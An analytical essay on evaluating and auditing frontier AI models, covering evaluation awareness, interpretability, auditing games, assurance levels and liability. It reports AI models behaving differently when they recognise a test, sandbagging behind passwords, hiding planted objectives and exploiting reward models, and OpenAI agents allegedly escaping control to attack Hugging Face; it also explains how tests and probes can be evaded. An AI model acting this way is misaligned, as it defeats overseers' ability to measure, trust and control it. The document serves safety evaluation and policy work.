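The model answered three of the 300 questions about pathogens. If those questions were a random sample of what customers will ask, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true failure rate would be about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent. This estimate assumes that customers' questions will resemble the test questions and that the model treats both alike. Testers can make the questions more realistic, but the second assumption may not hold if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

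Frontier models can often tell a test from ordinary use when someone asks them to. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked it up to five two-choice questions, such as whether a user would rely on the output or an evaluator would score it. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

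Li and colleagues then calculated how often a randomly chosen evaluation would score higher than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The twelve models they tested scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models tested each scored highest in their family. All three companies have since released stronger models, which may well do better.

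The scores show whether a model can recognise a test when asked directly, but it may not consider the possibility unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat the scores as an upper bound. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The records also contained clues that had little to do with testing. About three quarters of the evaluations were chats, compared with little more than half of the real use, which included more coding sessions. In a separate experiment on real conversations, 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores depended on which model had written the conversation, and every model rated Claude's conversations as most like real use.

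Models' unprompted remarks give a lower bound on how often they suspect they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in some tests. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from voicing this suspicion 20 per cent of the time to 80 per cent during its training. Models that do not write out their reasoning voiced it less than 1 per cent of the time, but they may have suspected it without saying so.

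Tests are less reliable when a model can recognise them, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model would give dangerous help in response to 1 per cent of real requests, but never when it recognised a test question. If it recognised no test questions, a test of 300 would miss this behaviour about 5 per cent of the time. If it recognised nine in ten, the same test would miss it about 74 per cent of the time, and testers would need 3,000 questions to reduce that to 5 per cent. If it recognised every test question, testers would never see a dangerous answer, however many questions they asked.

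Testers can try to make it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, suggests in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) editing a model's chain of thought so that it seems to have concluded that it is not being evaluated. He also suggests staging opportunities to misbehave and questioning many copies of a model that cannot coordinate their answers. Researchers at OpenAI have proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the last reply and having the new model write it again. When Li and colleagues tried this, replacing as many as nine of the final messages, the scores still depended on which model had written the original conversation, apparently because the remaining text kept traces of that model.

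Premise 1 is therefore a sound warning about extrapolation, but behavioural tests are not worthless. A test loses value as the model gets better at recognising it, and a developer that has not measured how well the model recognises the test does not know how much value it has lost.

### What internal evidence can add

Amodei compares testing a model for deception by observing its behaviour to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. You might learn something from the answer, but a terrorist has every reason to say no, just as anyone else would. Developers train a model until its outputs look good but do not normally train its activations to look good, so the activations should be harder to fake.

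Experiments on evaluation awareness, such as Anthropic's blackmail scenario for Sonnet 4.5, give this some support. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic also intervened on signals of evaluation awareness for its April 2026 system card on Claude Opus 4.7, and this too changed safety-relevant behaviour.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes similar interventions on open models. When the researchers pushed the activations of two Olmo 3 models and Qwen3-8B in the direction associated with evaluations, the models' outputs more often included suspicions of a test. The size of the effect varied by model, and strong pushes could degrade general performance. A tester who sees a model misbehave after such a push therefore has to rule out that the push simply damaged the model.

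Internal evidence will matter more if models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into its chain of thought.

Nanda now rejects a view he once shared with many people, that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, or even the only one. He calls it an "isolated demand for rigor" because, in his view, its supporters rightly dismiss behavioural tests as unreliable but assume without good reason that interpretability does not have equally deep problems. Superposition and errors in the tools prevent confident conclusions even about a model that is not deceptive.

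Nanda still wants to use both kinds of evidence because they can fail in different ways. Suppose a behavioural test and an internal test each miss one dangerous model in ten. If their failures are unrelated, the two together will miss one in a hundred, but if they miss the same models, the internal test adds nothing. Internal evidence can help catch dangerous models that behavioural tests miss, but how much it helps depends on error rates that researchers have begun to measure in games.

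### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another group, which does not know what the flaw is, tries to find it. Unlike a real safety assessment, a game has a known answer. In an influential 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only question the model and read its replies. Amodei notes that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. Since they could also search the training data, their success does not show that interpretability would have been enough without that data.

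Human teams are scarce, and they cannot repeat an investigation once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI agent, which could run the same investigation many times with different tools. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. One version secretly favoured Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and another gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The agent, a copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

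The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with an ordinary chat interface. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model. With this tool, an assistant model wrote many varied openings, the target continued them as raw text instead of as a conversation, and the investigator read the results. Two similar tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent.

Tools that used the model's activations helped with only some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained on documents describing the planted behaviour and then given the milder of two treatments against confession. On models given the harsher treatment, investigators with internal tools did about 3.5 to 4 percentage points worse than those with chat alone. One tool, which adjusted activations to make the model more honest, cut the overall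 success rate to 22.3 per cent. It often led models to admit to faults they did not have, which the investigator then pursued.

A tool can also find useful evidence that the investigator fails to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which pointed towards the flaw, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. In a more successful case, the same kind of tool helped the investigator detect a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 without it. With each of two of the tools that didn't use the model's internals, the investigator detected the bias in 15 runs.

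Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator or a human expert might learn more from the internal evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that they planted the behaviours by narrow training, which may make them easier to find than a flaw that developed gradually.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, got a different ranking of the tools. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which models hide what they can do. A red team prepared five models. Two performed worse than they could unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team had given them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause confusion. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and applying linear probes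 for deception.

The blue team identified one of the two sandbaggers, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three harmless models. Reading outputs worked badly because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model. The probes did better and detected deception in one sandbagger across many tasks, but the harmless models' odd habits also triggered them. A release rule based on the blue team's verdicts would have blocked three safe models and let through one that was hiding its abilities.

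In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct worked answer from the relevant test restored the sandbaggers' full performance, and the team found the sandbagger it had missed. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommend using such training to remove sandbagging before capability tests, even if nobody can tell whether the model was sandbagging. They warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms for its own reasons, and that one blue team and ten models, counting a trial game, are too few to estimate an error rate.

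The two sets of results are compatible. Most of the AuditBench models revealed their hidden behaviour in their outputs when given the right prompt, so tools that produced many prompts did well. The institute's sandbagging models produced outputs like those of a less capable model, so their transcripts contained little evidence of sandbagging. *Liars' Bench* (2025), a collection of lies and honest answers from four open-weight models, showed a similar pattern. Existing lie detectors did worst on lies that a reader could not have recognised from the transcript alone, which are the lies for which a regulator would most want evidence from inside the model.

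None of these studies supports a general claim that today's methods reliably detect hidden flaws. Developers' system cards can't establish this either, because nobody has a complete list of a real frontier model's flaws to check the results against. If Anthropic looks for signs of deception in a new Claude and finds none, the model may be honest or the method may have failed.

### Forecasts of reliability

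If the methods are not reliable now, the argument also depends on whether they will become so. Nanda does not expect human research alone to make them highly reliable, which he takes to mean something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. His most important reason, for the purposes of a release rule, is that it is much harder to show that a model contains no mechanism for deception than to find evidence of one. He asks whether researchers would have to understand 90 per cent of the model, 99 per cent or 99.99 per cent before they could be sure that they had not missed it. He adds that models might learn to obscure their internal reasoning and that researchers have no good way to measure their own progress. He offers this as an uncertain personal view, and allows that large numbers of AI systems doing research might find something that people have not.

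One reader who replied to the post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. Another answered that the explanations he knew of accounted for only about 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts of models they addressed.

Another reply on the LessWrong copy of the post argued that overseers don't need a complete inventory, only to know whether the general level of deception is high and rising or low and falling from one generation of models to the next. This aim is more achievable, and a testing requirement could adopt it. But it assumes that deception is widespread enough in a model to show up in an overall measure, so it would not help with a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances.

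Another reader doubted that evidence from a model's internals would convince anyone else that the model was deceptive. This matters more in law than in research, because a regulator that blocks a release has to defend its decision to a company with a lot of money at stake. A judge may accept a transcript of a model lying more readily than a high score from a probe.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reject the search for mechanisms more broadly. They argue that a frontier model is a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking every molecule. A current model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph of explanation in mind. They suggest that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. Any explanation short enough to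 understand must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

They also point to the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task, but found that these components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. According to the website version of AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, their leading approach. The autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

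The compression argument is strong against requiring developers to understand a whole model, since a faithful account of it could be as unreadable as its weights. It is weaker against requiring a test of one behaviour, which can ignore most of what the model does. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour a different way of looking inside models, called representation engineering, which finds patterns across many neurons that correspond to broad properties such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. Hendrycks helped to develop it, so he is not a disinterested judge, but required tests could use such methods without any account of the model's mechanisms.

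Their claim that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" is also harder to defend now than it was in May 2025. Anthropic has since changed Claude's answers in predictable ways by replacing concepts in the J-space. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become a convert to probes, which he called simple and boring but effective. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he cited Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where a simple adjustment of the activations had worked better than complicated methods.

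The most optimistic reply came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire. He argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026) gives the example of a well-known neuron that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed objects, since it also responds to cats and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. In 2023 he could interpret 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

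Cammarata's preliminary figure for Qwen3-32B, a newer open-weight model, is about 90 per cent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but warns against reading it as a jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent, because the two figures measure different things. Nanda's objection goes back to the problem of proving a negative. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to seize power whenever a neuron for socks was also active, so labelling every neuron would not explain what the model does with them. If Cammarata is right, the methods will improve faster than the critics expected, but he has not yet shown that anyone can use the labels to find a dangerous behaviour.

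Two leading research teams have lowered their ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring the results. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin said Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Requiring developers to understand their models would thus hold them to a goal that neither team now treats as its main one. Both teams' work is closer to what a testing requirement would involve, although the games suggest that such tests would still often give wrong results.

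### Medicines and diesel engines

Even a reliable method might not justify delaying release, since people can safely use many things they do not understand. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane explained how it relieves pain only in 1971. Psychiatrists have treated bipolar disorder with lithium since the middle of the twentieth century, and researchers still disagree about how it works. American law requires manufacturers to show that a drug is safe and effective, usually through controlled trials, but not to explain how it works. If it had required an explanation, patients would have waited decades for both drugs.

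Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) draws a similar parallel with steam engines. People ran them long before anyone could explain them, and the effort to explain them led to thermodynamics. On this view, use can come before understanding and help produce it. The comparison works less well as an argument against delaying release, because a developer can study a finished model for as long as it likes without releasing it. But outside researchers would have to wait for the developer's permission, and nobody would see how the model behaved with millions of users.

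Trials can stand in for an explanation of how a drug works partly because the drug's chemistry is the same in a study as in a pharmacy. Knowing who received the drug and who received a placebo can affect how patients and doctors respond, so researchers keep this information from both. Testers cannot similarly hide an evaluation from a model that can recognise one from the wording of the question. Drugs also reach patients one at a time, which gives doctors a chance to notice side effects and regulators a chance to withdraw the drug. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

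Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer parallel. Their software detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. In 2014, researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads, a test the software could not detect, and found far more pollution than the laboratory tests had shown. Analysts later found the code that detected the laboratory test by searching the software for one suspected function, and neither group needed to understand the whole engine.

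The history of medicine is therefore strong evidence against requiring, as a general rule, that models be understood before release. But it does not show that behavioural trials are enough for a model that acts differently when it is being tested. For such a model, the diesel case supports using better-disguised tests and inspecting the model's internals to check specific suspicions. Those inspections would be harder on a neural network than on a car, because engineers wrote the car's software line by line.

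### What a mandate would reward

Supporters can argue that a mandate would help create the methods it requires. A developer that could not sell its next model without passing a test of the model's internals would have a reason to spend much more on interpretability. Amodei expected some of this effect from disclosure alone, because companies would learn from one another and the public could see which of them behaved more responsibly. Neither effect has been properly tested, since no major law yet requires developers to report this work.

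A mandate might direct money to the wrong research. Sparse autoencoders were the most promising method at the start of 2025, and a statute that named them would have tied developers to a technique that Google DeepMind's researchers set aside that March. A law could let a regulator choose the method and update it more quickly, but the regulator would depend on researchers from the same few companies to tell it what worked.

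A mandate could also reward convincing but false explanations. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe two explanations that misled researchers. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly determined a model's decision, and they often look sensible. A 2020 study found that the highlights barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values, so the maps could hardly have reflected what the model had learned. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared on a different set of texts. A developer waiting for approval to release a product would have less reason than these researchers to check its explanation on other texts.

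Training against the test would be a more serious danger. Amodei compares interpretability to the hidden questions in an exam, which measure what a student knows only if she has not practised on them. Suppose an internal test detects deception in a model and the developer retrains it until the signal disappears. The training may have removed the deception, or it may have taught the model to represent it in a form the test misses, and the test result would be the same in either case. Amodei therefore advises developers to be very hesitant to train on interpretability results, and to avoid consulting them too often while training a model. A testing requirement would give developers a strong commercial reason to train on the results and to consult them often.

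A regulator could reduce this problem by keeping some of the tests secret and limiting how often a developer may retry. A reporting requirement would create less pressure, because the developer could release the model whatever the results. But the developer could still try ten methods and describe only the two with reassuring results, unless the law also required it to list the methods that had failed and report how many times it had retrained the model after a bad result.

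## What an audit is, and the argument for requiring one

Someone who could read a developer's unpublished test records would have a good chance of noticing that it had tried ten methods and described only two, even without understanding how the model works. Auditors do such checks in many industries, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they do them for frontier AI. The auditors would use non-public information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already test models for developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations might get more work if the law required audits.

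### The parts of an audit

Suppose the developer whose model answered three of the 300 questions about pathogens adds a new filter and claims that its safeguards fail less than once in 1,000 dangerous requests. An independent auditor checking this claim would first set her criteria: which requests count as dangerous, which answers count as failures, and how much evidence is enough. Her evidence could include the developer's unpublished results, her own tests and interviews with the staff who built the filter. She should state a level of assurance with her conclusion, because if she said only that the safeguards "appear adequate", nobody could tell how far to rely on it.

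People often use "audit" for activities that lack some of these parts. An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. If the auditor sends the model 1,000 dangerous requests and counts the harmful answers, she has carried out an evaluation, and the count becomes part of her evidence. She still has to check whether she tested the same model and filter that customers use.

In red-teaming, skilled people try to make the safeguards fail by any means they can think of. They may find a weakness that a fixed list of questions would miss, but if they find none, they have not measured how often the safeguards fail.

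Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, often issued after an audit. Gomez, Buick and colleagues point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) that frontier developers already hold security certificates. A customer who sees the certificate learns that the company passed, but not how narrowly it passed or what the auditor left out.

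Internal auditors check a company's controls from within. They report to the board of directors, which gives them some independence from the managers whose work they examine. Gomez and colleagues trace the profession back to the 1930s and note that it is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. The EU's Code of Practice requires the developers that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management works, and to report the results to the board. Internal auditors could do that job. But Brundage and colleagues do not consider them independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance on their own. Apollo Research, an external auditor, suggests one reason in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*: internal auditors may be lenient because they do not want to seem to slow down their colleagues.

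A third-party compliance review is a narrower kind of external audit, in which an outsider checks whether a developer is following its own safety framework. According to *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, such reviews can increase compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but they can also create security risks, add costs and damage its reputation. The criteria are the developer's own commitments, so a developer that dropped its commitment to test for biological risks could pass without testing for them. Most of the changes Zhu found in safety frameworks weakened or removed a commitment.

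### Auditing a model and auditing a company

An auditor could correctly conclude that the filter works in the developer's chat product and still miss the company's greatest danger. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning a wrong conclusion about the whole from examining one part. The developer may have other models the auditor never saw, such as a research version without the filter, or may change the filter's settings a week after the audit. Customers may connect the model to other software and split a dangerous project into requests that each look harmless. Thieves may copy the weights from a poorly guarded server and run the model without the filter.

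An audit of only OpenAI's released products, such as ChatGPT, would not have covered its internal model development, where the July attack on Hugging Face began. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in what it believed to be an isolated environment. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with its models, and that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped.

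Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. A company that cannot account for how it used its computers may have lost track of its training runs or be hiding one.

Gomez and colleagues compare three subjects for an internal audit, and the comparison is useful for external audits too. An audit of the model gives the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but it goes out of date fastest because people keep finding new ways round the safeguards. The systems around the model, such as access controls and monitoring, change more slowly. Governance, such as the rules about who may overrule the safety team, changes more slowly still, so an audit of it stays accurate longest. But even excellent governance is only indirect evidence of what a model can do.

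### How much assurance an audit gives

In other industries, auditors and reviewers give either limited or reasonable assurance about a claim. With limited assurance, an auditor typically reports that she found nothing to suggest the claim was false. With reasonable assurance, she has gathered enough evidence to state that the claim is true in all important respects, although she could still be mistaken.

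For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditors take less on trust.

| Level | Duration | What the auditors examine | Deception they could withstand | When feasible (January 2026 forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, with a small amount of internal information about it | None, since they take most company statements at face value | Already feasible |
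| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | One or more systems and the company's wider practices, using internal documents, samples of logs and staff interviews | Selective reporting in the areas they sample, but not a sustained effort to deceive them | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any model, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, but not tampering with the monitoring or collusion among several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
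| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The whole company, with hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections by several teams | Well-funded, determined cheating, unless the method is entirely new | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor would check the claim about the filter by sending her own dangerous requests, but she would take the company's word that she was testing the product on sale. At AAL-2, she would confirm that she was testing the product on sale and repeat some of the company's tests, so she would probably notice if the company had published only its best results. At AAL-3, she would see changes to the filter as the company made them. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties, and Brundage and colleagues think it might one day be used to check an agreement between the United States and China.

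In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately, and counted METR's review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from its models among the first examples. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They described AAL-3 as at least very difficult then and AAL-4 as infeasible, and both of their 2027 dates assumed that significant investment would begin soon. They call the levels "preliminary sketches", which are based on judgement and precedents from other industries, not on measurements of how often auditors at each level catch a company that is cheating.

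### Testing a claim of one failure in 1,000

Suppose the auditor sends n dangerous requests and the safeguards stop every one. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent. With any higher failure rate, the auditor would have seen at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

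After 300 clean tests, she can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1 per cent. After 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.3 per cent, still three times the rate the developer claims. She needs about 3,000 clean tests to support the claim of less than one failure in 1,000. If one test fails, she needs about 4,700 in total.

The 95 per cent allows only for bad luck in the choice of tests. The developer could still have given the auditor a stricter filter than the one customers have, so she also needs a way to check that she is testing the same system they use.

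The tests must also be independent of one another and come from the same pool as real requests. Suppose she wrote 30 questions and reworded each 100 times. If all the versions of a question succeed or fail together, her 3,000 tests count as only 30, and the upper bound rises to about 10 per cent.

Attackers break these assumptions on purpose. Suppose that one wording in 10,000 gets past the filter. For wordings chosen at random, the developer's claim is true by a wide margin, and 3,000 random tests would miss the weakness about 74 per cent of the time. But an attacker uses each refusal to improve his next request. Once he finds a wording that works, he reuses it and perhaps shares it with others. The safeguards then fail every time he tries, even though the auditor's estimate was correct for the requests she sampled.

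The auditor can deal with this by measuring something else, such as how long a skilled team needs to get round the safeguards, and whether the developer notices the attack and closes the gap. A finding that five experts failed in 200 hours does not give a failure rate, and a sixth might succeed, but it is better evidence of whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to test safeguards under strong attack.

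### The argument for making audits compulsory

If a model helps someone cause a disaster, most of the victims will be people who neither built the model nor chose to use it. The company that built it benefits from releasing it and holds most of the evidence about the danger. The company cannot publish all of that evidence, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. An independent auditor could examine the evidence in confidence and publish her conclusions. But companies under competitive pressure will not volunteer for thorough audits, so the law should require them.

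The point about victims is strongest for catastrophic harm. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests, yet hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked it for about two and a half days. Developers also suffer, through lawsuits and lost customers, but a company cannot lose more than it owns, and the damage to others may be far greater. The case for compulsory audits is weaker for ordinary faults, such as mediocre code, because the customer bears much of the loss and can switch to another supplier.

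Developers gain from releasing models, but this does not always decide whether they release one. Brundage and colleagues describe commercial pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early. However, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model because the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. The public knows about that decision because OpenAI disclosed it, but nobody outside the industry knows how often developers had similar doubts and released the model anyway.

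Some of the evidence must stay confidential. A full account of how a model could help make a pathogen might help someone make one, and published test questions could end up in the training data of later models. But companies also withhold information that would endanger nobody, and Brundage and colleagues agree that companies could and should publish more. Confidentiality is a good reason to add audits to disclosure, but it does not excuse developers from publishing the rest.

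An independent auditor can verify some claims better than others. She can establish whether the company tested the same checkpoint it released and whether its managers followed their own release procedure. She can be much less sure how the model will behave in situations nobody has tested. In the UK AI Security Institute's game for detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, investigators at first misjudged four out of five models.

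Outside checks have been useful. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers dealt with before release. Apollo Research argues that audits are worthwhile even if they catch only some flaws, which is right as long as people do not mistake a partial check for a complete one.

Most voluntary checks were limited at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users and usually tested a model only once, although companies often updated their systems afterwards. Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that outside checks covered companies' governance or their compliance with their safety frameworks. Competition may be part of the reason, because a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one without the cost and delay of an audit. Customers could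 demand audits, but Brundage and colleagues note that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., put little emphasis on having customers.

OpenAI went considerably further in November 2026, when it announced agreements with four outside evaluators:

- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
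- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks.
- Transluce, another organisation that studies AI models, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- The interpretability company Goodfire will analyse models during training.

According to ITPro, the evaluators can receive checkpoints, source code, training data and access to staff, depending on what each evaluation requires. Voluntary checks can therefore be deep. But OpenAI announced the agreements after a damaging incident, and said they supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessments. Each of the four evaluators also has its own assignment, and none is auditing the whole company. Goodfire will publish its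 findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Political pressure can also produce serious checks without a statute, so the premise about competition needs qualifying. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that a mandate could burden developers without a matching gain in safety. They suggest that governments begin by requiring audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence, though this would not cover developers that sell nothing to the government.

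### Auditing without agreed standards

Safety auditors of frontier models have no equivalent of the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors use to check a company's accounts. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist, and that current laws generally require developers only to have a safety policy of some kind. A critic can fairly object that a certificate would then mean very little, because the developer might have set its own threshold for biological risk so high that every model would pass.

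Auditors can check factual claims without an agreed definition of safety. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran 3,000 tests and that the filter stopped every request, even if experts disagreed about whether one failure in 1,000 was acceptable. Auditors who worked with several developers would also learn which practices were effective, which could help others write standards. A first standard for how evaluators should work, AEF-1, already covers matters such as their independence and the limits on their access, but it does not set a maximum level of risk for models.

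Writing detailed safety criteria in a hurry would create another problem, because once approval depends on a score, a company's staff will work to improve the score whether or not the model becomes safer (Goodhart's law). Standards bodies also tend to take years to revise standards, while AI can change greatly in months. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining lasting, general goals with methods that auditors can keep revising. They also mention proposals for governments to set an acceptable level of risk in certain areas and for private bodies to work out how to achieve it.

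Such proposals would leave governments to decide what is safe enough, which is sensible because auditors have no special authority to decide it. The objection is therefore serious for a law requiring every model to "pass a safety audit", since the legislature would first have to define passing. It is much less serious for a law requiring auditors to verify developers' claims.

### Too much trust in a clean report

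Apollo Research, itself an auditor, lists false confidence among the dangers of auditing. It also mentions "safety washing", in which a company uses an audit to look safer than it is. For example, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence of a particular danger in three weeks of testing, and the company might then announce that independent experts had found its model safe.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could do harm. Suppose that ten of every 100 models have a dangerous flaw, and that auditors catch six of them and raise no false alarms. Four of the 94 models with clean reports are then dangerous, so the chance that an approved model is dangerous is about 4 per cent, down from 10 per cent before the audit. But suppose that hospitals and banks take a clean report as proof of safety and use each approved model for three times as much sensitive work. The four dangerous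 models would then do more harm than all ten would have done at the old rate of use.

Auditors can reduce this danger by stating the limits of their work. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, its level of assurance and anything the auditors left out. They also want certificates to lapse when the company makes an important change. Experience in finance suggests that this will help only partly. Many people still believe that a financial audit guarantees there is no fraud, although auditors promise much less, and Brundage and colleagues call this "expectations gap" persistent.

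Without audits, the public would have only developers' reassurances, which can also create false confidence. Audits are most dangerous when officials relax other protections in return for them. Brundage and colleagues warn against broadly shielding developers from lawsuits in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors.

### Suing developers after the harm

Some people would rely on those lawsuits instead. If courts made developers pay for the damage they caused, developers would have a reason to take sensible precautions, and legislators would not have to decide in advance which tests to require. A supporter of this approach could cite California's suit against OpenAI, which Bonta filed about four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation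 from each defendant found responsible, and the return of money that people lost. According to the Associated Press, he also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he considers risky.

OpenAI had reasons to improve after the attack, even before the suit. The Los Angeles Times reports that the company called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was introducing stricter controls on agents and more isolated test environments. Supporters of liability would expect this response from a company that has been publicly embarrassed and might have to pay damages.

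However, someone who sues also needs evidence, and the developer holds much of it. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He alleges it then answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, a state attorney general with subpoena powers struggled to obtain information that an auditor inside the company could have seen at the time.

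The penalties may not be large enough to change a developer's behaviour. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the civil penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But the court could count many more violations, such as one for every misled customer, and having to give up profits could cost OpenAI far more.

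Liability is also least effective for the most serious harms. A developer cannot pay more compensation than its assets are worth, and after a pathogen attack it might be impossible to prove which model the attacker used. Legislators have often acted only after such harms occurred. The United States began requiring approval of new medicines only after a sulfanilamide preparation killed more than 100 people in 1937.

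A legislature can require audits and also hold developers liable for harm. An auditor's records could help a court decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and a careful developer could use them in its defence. Insurers that expected to pay for harm might insist on audits even without a mandate, but some have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies.

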